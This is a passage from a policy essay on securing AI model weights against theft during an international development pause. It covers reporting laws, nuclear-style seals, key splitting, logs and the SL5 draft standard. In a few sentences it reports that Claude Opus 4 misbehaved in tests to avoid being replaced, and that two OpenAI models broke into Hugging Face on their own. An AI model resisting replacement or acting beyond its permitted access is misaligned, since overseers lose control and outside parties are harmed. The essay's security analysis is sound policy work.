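Let R be what reporting would cost the developer, P the penalty if it hides the theft and the truth comes out, and q the chance that it does. A developer that cares only about its own losses will report if

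R < qP

If a hidden theft has a 30% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than 3.3 times what the developer would lose by reporting it. Partners could raise the penalty, but the chance of discovery may be very low when only the thief and a handful of employees know. It may be easier to reduce the loss from reporting by promising not to punish a developer that reports promptly. A complete amnesty would weaken the incentive to protect the weights, so the partners could still penalize poor security that inspectors find, whether or not a theft has happened.

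Governments have their own reasons to keep a theft secret. A government that learns of one through a spy may keep quiet to protect the spy, as prosecutors did to protect American codebreaking in Theodore Hall's case. It may also want to watch the thief, or fear that an announcement would start a race. The other partners are worst off if a government knows the pause has failed and secretly resumes its own work while they continue to hold back.

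### What developers have to report by law

*California SB 53*, the first American state law on this, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". As long as nobody was hurt, a government could copy a held model, run it in secret for years and train a stronger successor without the law requiring the developer to report the theft.

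The New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE Act went further. It counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature took up in January 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the act's definition of a safety incident with California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

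Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of model weights, even if nobody has been injured. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident. It's less clear whether this requirement covers models that their developers never put on the EU market, which are the kind a pause would often hold back.

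| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | July 2025 for the code; EU enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Covers a theft that has injured nobody | No | No | Yes |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of it; a reasonable suspicion is enough |
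| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Who receives the report | State emergency office | Office in the state's financial regulator | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

All three duties begin only when the developer knows or suspects something, so none of them applies to a silent failure. New York's wording prevents a developer from avoiding the duty by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from facts it already has, but it doesn't require the developer to look for those facts. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days may never have anything to report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes the European duty as one to report what is known, "not to know the unknowable immediately". The code does call for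 signatories to watch police reports, the news, social media and research papers for incidents, which might help if a thief used the model openly.

A report might not reach the other partners either. California and New York exempt these reports from their public records laws and publish only anonymised summaries. California may pass reports to the federal government and New York to other government bodies, but neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign partner. A pause agreement would need its own reporting rule, which should cover every known or reasonably suspected theft of held weights.

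Existing law may make lying riskier than silence. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew about a theft but assured its partners that the weights were safe could probably break this rule, even if it had no duty to report the theft.

Enforcement in Europe has only just begun. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had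 learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Unlike that break-in, which had an outside victim, a theft of weights might be known only to the developer and the thief.

### Why a recount works for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors also have to reassure governments that distrust each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works from stated goals for what its inspectors should be able to detect. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, these goals require inspectors to do enough work to conclude that nobody has diverted a "significant quantity" of material over an accounting period, usually a year. They must also inspect often enough to conclude that nobody has removed material abruptly. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb.

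Nuclear inspectors can't measure everything all the time, so they put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. Nuclear Engineering International explains that these methods let inspectors measure material less often and show that its containment is intact. While the seals and camera record are unbroken, inspectors have what they call continuity of knowledge and can rely on their last measurement without repeating it.

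If a seal breaks, the inspectors lose that continuity. The break doesn't prove theft, since a forklift may have hit the container. They open it and measure the contents again. If the expected amount is there, they can put on a new seal and carry on.

Measurement error also limits recounts. The most precise laboratory methods have an uncertainty of about 0.1 to 1%. At 0.5%, inspectors would know the contents of a 100-kilogram store to within about half a kilogram, so a recount works well for a sealed store of ordinary size. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, the same uncertainty means the count could be off by 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities.

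Inspectors can't detect the theft of weights by checking for missing files, because a thief copies the weights and leaves every file in place. If somebody breaks the seal on a machine that holds a model, inspectors can only search the surviving records for traces of copying, and any doubt that remains after the search will last for the rest of the pause.

Small gaps therefore add up. Suppose cameras or seals fail four times a year, and each failure gives a thief a 1% chance of copying the weights unnoticed. After five years, or 20 failures, the chance that a thief has a copy is 18%. In a plutonium store, a good recount after each failure would remove almost all the doubt.

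Partners in a pause could still borrow the idea of stated goals. Their "significant quantity" would be one complete copy of a held model. Their deadline would be the breakout time minus the time they need to respond, or six months in the earlier example of a thief with a full set of chips. They might then aim for a 90% chance of noticing any theft within six months. An inspector could report that a developer had missed this goal, perhaps because its logs were incomplete, without accusing anyone of theft or cheating. The partners could then act on the report before they had to decide whether the pause was over.

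### How much doubt should end a pause?

A simple rule can at least show what the partners disagree about. Let B be the benefit of another year of pausing if nobody has stolen the weights, and C the loss from another year if somebody has. Both are measured against ending the pause now. If Q is the chance that a thief has the weights, another year is worth (1 − Q)B − QC on average. This is positive, and the partners should continue, as long as

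Q < B / (B + C)

If C is three times B, they should stop when the chance of a theft reaches 25%. The table applies this rule to the earlier estimates, assuming a theft rate of 0.1 a year and a hold in which nobody has noticed a theft.

| Loss C compared with benefit B | Stop when Q reaches | Years until then if victims never discover 30% of thefts | Years if they never discover 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
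| Equal | 50% | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| 3 times | 25% | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.3 | 1.6 |

If victims eventually discovered every theft, Q would stay below all three limits. If the model had been in use for a year with poor protection before the pause, as in the earlier example, Q would reach the 25% limit after 3.9 years instead of 6.9.

These rates are invented, and B and C are harder to estimate than Q. A partner that fears losing control of AI will place a high value on a year of safety research, while one that mainly fears a rival will place a high value on C. If one partner's limit is 50% and another's is 10%, and the pause needs both, the partner with the 10% limit decides when it ends.

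The rule also treats C as fixed. But a thief who is building on the stolen model gets further ahead each year, so C should grow and the limit should fall. If the thief has no chips, ending the pause might make things worse even after a confirmed theft. In that case C would be negative, and the partners should continue the pause however sure they were of the theft.

Another omission is that the partners have options besides continuing or stopping. If Q is 30% and the limit is 25%, they could order a search before ending the pause. If a search able to detect half of such thefts found nothing, Q would fall to about 18% and the pause could go on. Even a search able to detect only 23% of them would bring Q just under 25% if it found nothing. Since partners can't easily restart a pause once they have ended it, a search is usually worth trying first.

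An outsider who wants the pause to end could exploit a published limit by planting signs of a theft to push the partners over it. The partners would probably be wiser to treat crossing the limit as a reason to meet and investigate than as an automatic exit.

### Does this doubt defeat pausing?

There is a good case that theft makes long pauses self-defeating. The chance of a theft grows every year, while the pause keeps a stolen copy from going out of date. Chips also keep improving, so a thief can do more with the same weights in year five than in year one. AI Lab Watch argues that if thieves can immediately take AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, a developer can't give safety much priority without falling behind. In a pause, the participants who keep their word would fall behind.

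This argument is weaker if the pause also improves security. The main drawback of the highest level of protection is that it slows development, according to AI Lab Watch, and a company that adopts it alone becomes less competitive. During a pause nobody is racing to develop the next model, so developers could adopt security measures that they would otherwise reject. A pause also makes the weights more tempting to steal, and nobody has measured whether that effect is larger than the gain in security.

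Others could reply that a breached pause is still useful. One thief has the model, but every other developer is still holding back, so fewer organisations could make a catastrophic mistake. The thief also needs chips. In the earlier breakout example, a thief with one hundredth of a full set of chips would need 90 months to get from the stolen model to the dangerous level, which is longer than most proposed pauses. Partners who suspect a theft could tighten controls on chips instead of resuming the race. There is already some political interest in such controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of slowing it down, including three American bills that Mowshowitz thinks are worth supporting.

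This reply is convincing only if the pause is meant to buy time for research and the likely thief is short of chips.

Amodei's proposals suggest a compromise of relying only on short or partial slowdowns. According to ABC News, he argued that slowing progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage while possibly making AI much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. A country that secretly keeps a few missiles above the cap gains little, and the hope is that a thief would likewise gain little over partners who kept making progress.

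A partial slowdown allows for more doubt only if it reduces the loss after a theft by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit, as Amodei's argument implies it would. If it halves both B and C, the limit B/(B + C) doesn't change. If C starts at three times B, and a partial slowdown halves the benefit but cuts the loss to a sixth of its original size, the limit rises from 25% to 50%. Nobody has shown that the real numbers look like this.

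A theft would also do the least damage to the agreements that Amodei considers easiest to reach. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons is worth keeping even if somebody steals a model, because the parties give up very little by signing it. The same is mostly true of an agreement to test models before release. He ranks a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors as harder to reach, and the parties would lose more if a thief ignored it.

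The chance of an unnoticed theft stays low during a short pause, at least if the weights were safe when the pause began. With 30% of thefts never discovered, the estimated chance was 6% after one year and 9% after two, both below the strictest limit in the table. But for the model that had been in use for a year with poor protection, the chance was already 17% when the pause began, which is above that limit. A year or two also may not be enough for the research. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years, partners would have to choose between giving the research enough time and keeping the pause short enough to trust.

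## How can weights be held for years so that a theft would show or matter less?

Partners in a long pause can decide how developers store the weights, though waiting and searching can't remove their doubts about theft. Good storage can make theft rarer, speed up its discovery, reduce the share of thefts that nobody ever discovers, or limit what a thief can do. Most arrangements help with only one or two of these.

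### Dividing the key

If nobody needs to use the weights, the developer can encrypt them, disconnect the storage from every network and keep the decryption key somewhere else. A thief then needs both the encrypted files, which are terabytes in size, and the key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper. The key is the weak point because one bribed keyholder could copy it in a minute.

The developer can divide the key so that no single person has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose five people each get a share, and any three of them can restore the key. The key is a number, say 7. The developer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses all three to define a curve:

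y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The holders receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Only one curve of this type passes through any three points, so three holders can work out its height at x = 0, which is the key. The holders of shares 1, 2 and 3 would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't do this because many different curves pass through their two points. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic with remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.)

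If a thief has a 5% chance each year of secretly copying a given share, the chance of copying at least three of the five in a year is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a key that one person keeps. The method also makes it less likely that the key is lost accidentally. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing the key is under 1%, compared with 41% if opening the files required all five shares.

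These figures assume the holders are independent. If all five work for the same company, one intelligence operation might compromise them all, and even a 1% yearly chance of that would make the total risk almost ten times as high. Partners could therefore spread the shares across countries. If an American and a Chinese partner each held two shares and a neutral body held the fifth, neither partner could open the files alone. This split would also stop a developer from secretly using its own held model, but only if the developer had no other readable copy.

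Al Ramiah and colleagues describe model locking, a way to prevent such copies. Special chips encrypt the weights during training, and nobody can use the model outside approved environments until an oversight body grants a key. Locking could help with future models, but it can't rule out a spare copy of a model that a developer trained on ordinary chips.

### Seals, witnesses and fresh shares

The internet's address system already depends on a key that many people guard together. Computers use it to check that nobody has tampered with the addresses they receive. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates these addresses, keeps the key in two facilities, in California and Virginia, according to its 2023 publication *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies*. The devices that store the key erase it if somebody opens, drops or shakes them.

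ICANN uses the key every three months in a ceremony that lasts three to eight hours and needs at least a dozen people. Each site has seven officers with keys to safe deposit boxes, and at least three of them attend, according to a presentation by Ondřej Filip. Staff store every component in tamper-evident bags and film whenever anyone opens or moves a bag. If a bag goes missing or someone opens it without permission, ICANN treats the contents as compromised.

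IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets the rules for the ceremonies and forbids anyone to be alone in the room. Seven people from outside the organisation keep shares of a recovery key in bank safe deposit boxes or similar places, and must prove once a year that they still have the shares.

Seals give the next inspector a good chance of discovering a physical theft that might otherwise leave no trace, though they don't stop the thief. If inspectors come every three months, a broken seal goes unnoticed for at most three months. An intelligence service might be able to open a bag and reseal it perfectly, so partners should not rely on seals alone.

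If the seal on a machine with readable weights is broken, the weights may have been copied, and a recount can't rule that out. A broken seal on one share of a divided key is less serious, because a thief would still need two more shares. The partners can also make the stolen share useless by issuing new shares of the same key from a different curve, such as y = 7 + 5x + x². A thief who combined old shares 1 and 2 with new share 3, which is 31, would calculate 4 instead of the key, 7.

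The partners can also replace the shares on a schedule, in case a thief has secretly copied some. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, a thief would have an 8% chance of collecting three over five years if the shares never changed, but a 0.6% chance if the partners replaced them every year. This is one of the few measures that protect against a theft nobody has noticed, but it can't help once a thief has the readable weights or three shares from the same set.

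### Logs for the whole hold

The developer can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The developer could send partners the latest fingerprint every day. The partners would learn nothing about the log's contents, but an inspector could detect whether an intruder had rewritten last year's entries.

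RAND recommends a log that people can add to but not edit as early as SL2, and hardware protection for logs at SL4. These measures protect existing records, but an intruder may be able to stop the system from recording a theft. Partners should therefore treat an unexplained gap in the log as a sign of possible tampering.

Storing records for years costs little. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a model's use adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. A held model that handled 10 GB a day would produce about 18 TB in five years, which fits on a few hard drives. Network logs would take up more space, but a developer with one quiet facility should still be able to keep them for as long as it holds the weights.

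Logs make a later search for theft much more useful, though they do nothing to prevent it. In the earlier example, when a search after five years found nothing, the remaining chance of theft was 18% with 90 days of logs and 2.4% with logs for the whole hold.

### A clean start and repeated searches

An intruder who is already in the network when the pause begins could copy the weights just before staff encrypt them. The developer can reduce this risk by searching the old systems and moving the weights to a newly built environment:

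1. Staff preserve the old logs, disks and memory, since rebuilding the machines would destroy evidence.
2. They look for every copy of the weights, including backups. RAND warns that an organisation may have several untracked copies. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.
3. An outside team searches the preserved material for signs of an intrusion.
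4. Staff install software from a trusted source on new machines and record the correct configuration, so that later checks can reveal changes.
5. They carry the weights across on encrypted drives, check that nothing else came with them, and erase the old copies.

A rebuild makes later theft rarer and gives monitoring a better starting point. Inference verification, for example, must be calibrated on an uncompromised machine. But new hardware may contain a hidden flaw. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

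A rebuild can't affect a copy that has already left, so only the search can reduce doubt about thefts from before the pause.

Repeated searches speed up the discovery of thefts that leave traces. Different teams should do them, preferably on dates that staff don't know in advance. RAND recommends frequent assessments from SL3, and at SL4 it adds regular attempts by testers to steal the weights. A sealed store is easier to inspect than a busy data centre, so each new team needs to learn less about how the developer protects the weights.

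### Deleting the strongest models

The September 2026 proposal on breakout time calls for destroying the weights of some existing models, so that anyone trying to build a dangerous model would have to start from a weaker one. In an example with invented capability levels, this would raise the breakout time from 9 months to 30. The gain would be smaller if an open model were stronger than the strongest permitted model, because a cheater could start from the open model instead.

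Deleting weights prevents future thefts but doesn't remove copies already stolen. Suppose the developer in the earlier example deletes its model on the first day of the pause, when there is a 17% chance that a thief already has it. No new thefts can happen, and victims gradually discover some of the old ones, so after five years without an alarm, the chance that a thief has the model falls to just under 10%. It would be 29% if the developer had kept the weights under the protection assumed in that example.

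Partners would also have to trust that the developer had not kept a copy. They could watch it destroy a key, much as outsiders can watch old equipment being destroyed at ICANN's ceremonies. IANA broadcast *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) live in April, and the agenda included destroying two devices of the kind that hold the root key. Witnesses can confirm that a device no longer works, but not that nobody copied its contents earlier. Deletion could therefore leave an honest developer worse off than a cheating one.

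Some developers have also promised to keep their models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of later models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to keep the models available for research and to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

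Safety is another reason for Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no other option, so a plan to delete a capable model might lead that model to resist. But the commitment doesn't appear to cover a finished model that Anthropic neither released nor used much internally, which is the sort of model a pause might hold back.

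Developers who delete a model still know how they made it. In its work on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND points out that these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain than weights. A developer with enough chips could therefore train a similar model again, which makes deletion less drastic for honest developers but also less effective against dishonest ones.

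### What the SL5 draft requires

The most detailed plan for protecting weights that are in use is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It would keep the model on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, only machines in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated area inside a single building, could read the weights. The draft's main requirements for the enclave are:

- Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff must carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives.
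- The machines run only software that staff have tested and digitally signed.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times, and they must escort anyone without the highest internal clearance.
- Critical operations on the weights need two approvals, which the developer can enforce by dividing a key.
- The chips resist or detect tampering, and may erase sensitive data in response.
- Shielded racks block radio signals that could reveal what the chips are computing.

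The hardware limit is especially useful because it should work "even if attempts go undetected". Most other defences fail against an unnoticed thief, but this one slows every thief who uses the network. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open the exact limit on outgoing data, but a long hold would need a very low one. To keep 1 TB of weights from leaving within five years, the limit must be about 550 MB a day, roughly the speed of an old dial-up modem. If the thief can first compress the weights a hundredfold, the limit must be about 5.5 MB a day. That is still about 900,000 words of English, which may be enough for a small research team but not for thousands of AI agents.

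The draft concentrates on measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings, chip purchases and staff vetting. Chip makers have to include security features before they finalise a design. The draft notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some protections, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. It sets no period for keeping logs.

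MATS, a research training programme, reports that the team behind the draft is building mock Security Level 5 (SL5) data centres with frontier developers. The team's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. A sealed model could probably be strongly protected sooner, since an encrypted drive in a vault needs no special AI chips.

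Pause partners would also need independent verification of a facility's security, which the draft lacks. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify the facility, and lists as an open question whether such self-certification means much. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping weights in a few places under security that another party can verify.

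### Research needs the model to run

Sealing a model is the safest way to store it, but researchers can't study a sealed model, and studying models is one of the main reasons for pausing. Once somebody decrypts the model and runs it, insiders, suppliers and physical attackers again have a way to reach the weights.

In 2025, Thiergart said it was unsolved whether developers could run models at all under SL5. The 2026 draft lets them run models for internal work, including further training and research into how the model works, but not for customers on the open internet. Under the draft, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside the enclave, so every new experiment would have to wait for testing and approval.

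The table compares three ways of holding a model. The theft rates are invented, and the last row assumes that nobody had a copy at the start and that victims never discover 30% of thefts. For simplicity, it also assumes the same speed of discovery in all three cases.

| | Sealed | Run in an isolated facility | Still serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on the model | None | Most kinds, but slowly | All kinds |
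| Main routes for a thief | Enough shares of the key, together with the encrypted files | Insiders, suppliers, physical attacks and slow leaks | All the usual routes |
| Thefts per year | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an unnoticed theft after five years | 2% | 6% | 19% |

Isolation might still be worthwhile even if it made research take twice as long. At these rates, two years of research on a model that serves customers would carry an 18% chance of theft, while four years in an isolated facility would carry 11%. But the pause would have to last two years longer, which has its own drawbacks. Thiergart warned that the strict separation of information used in secret government programmes would be too costly for AI companies, and that few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. A pause would make lost speed less of a problem, but it would not make engineers more willing to move.

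Partners could also run the model for part of the hold and seal it for the rest. If they used it for research in an isolated facility for a year and then sealed it for four, the chance of an unnoticed theft would be about 2.5%, barely above the chance for a model sealed throughout. While it was sealed, researchers could continue on weaker models, and partners could agree to reopen it for a specific experiment. This would work best if researchers knew early which experiments needed the strongest model, and often they won't.

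### Planning as if a theft has already happened

Because nobody can rule out an undiscovered theft, partners could design the agreement as if one had occurred. They could set fixed review dates and let the pause expire unless they renew it. In the breakout example, they had six months to notice a thief with a full set of chips, so a yearly review would be too infrequent. At each review they could examine broken seals, missing logs, the results of searches, and intelligence about other countries' progress. But every review also gives a reluctant partner a chance to leave.

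They should also agree in advance what to do if somebody discovers a theft:

1. The victim preserves the evidence and tells its partners within a fixed time.
2. The other developers search their own systems for the same traces.
3. Governments warn the organisations that the thief is most likely to attack.
4. Partners tighten controls on chips while they investigate.
5. They meet by a set date, and nobody resumes development before then.

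The September proposal would similarly reduce the number of chips anyone may hold if somebody released a model above the permitted level. After the theft in the breakout example, restoring a breakout time of 30 months would mean limiting the thief to about 9% of a full set of chips. That would be a very severe restriction, and it would do little against a state that already had its own data centres.

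Partners can prepare for attacks without knowing whether a theft has happened. Before sealing the model, a developer could use it to find flaws in important software and give the owners time to fix them. A thief with the same model would probably look for many of the same flaws. Governments could improve the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment in case someone uses the model to design a virus. These defences would make even an undetected theft less harmful and would help against other models with similar abilities. They would help much less against a thief who is secretly building a stronger model, because defenders can't test their work against a model they don't have.
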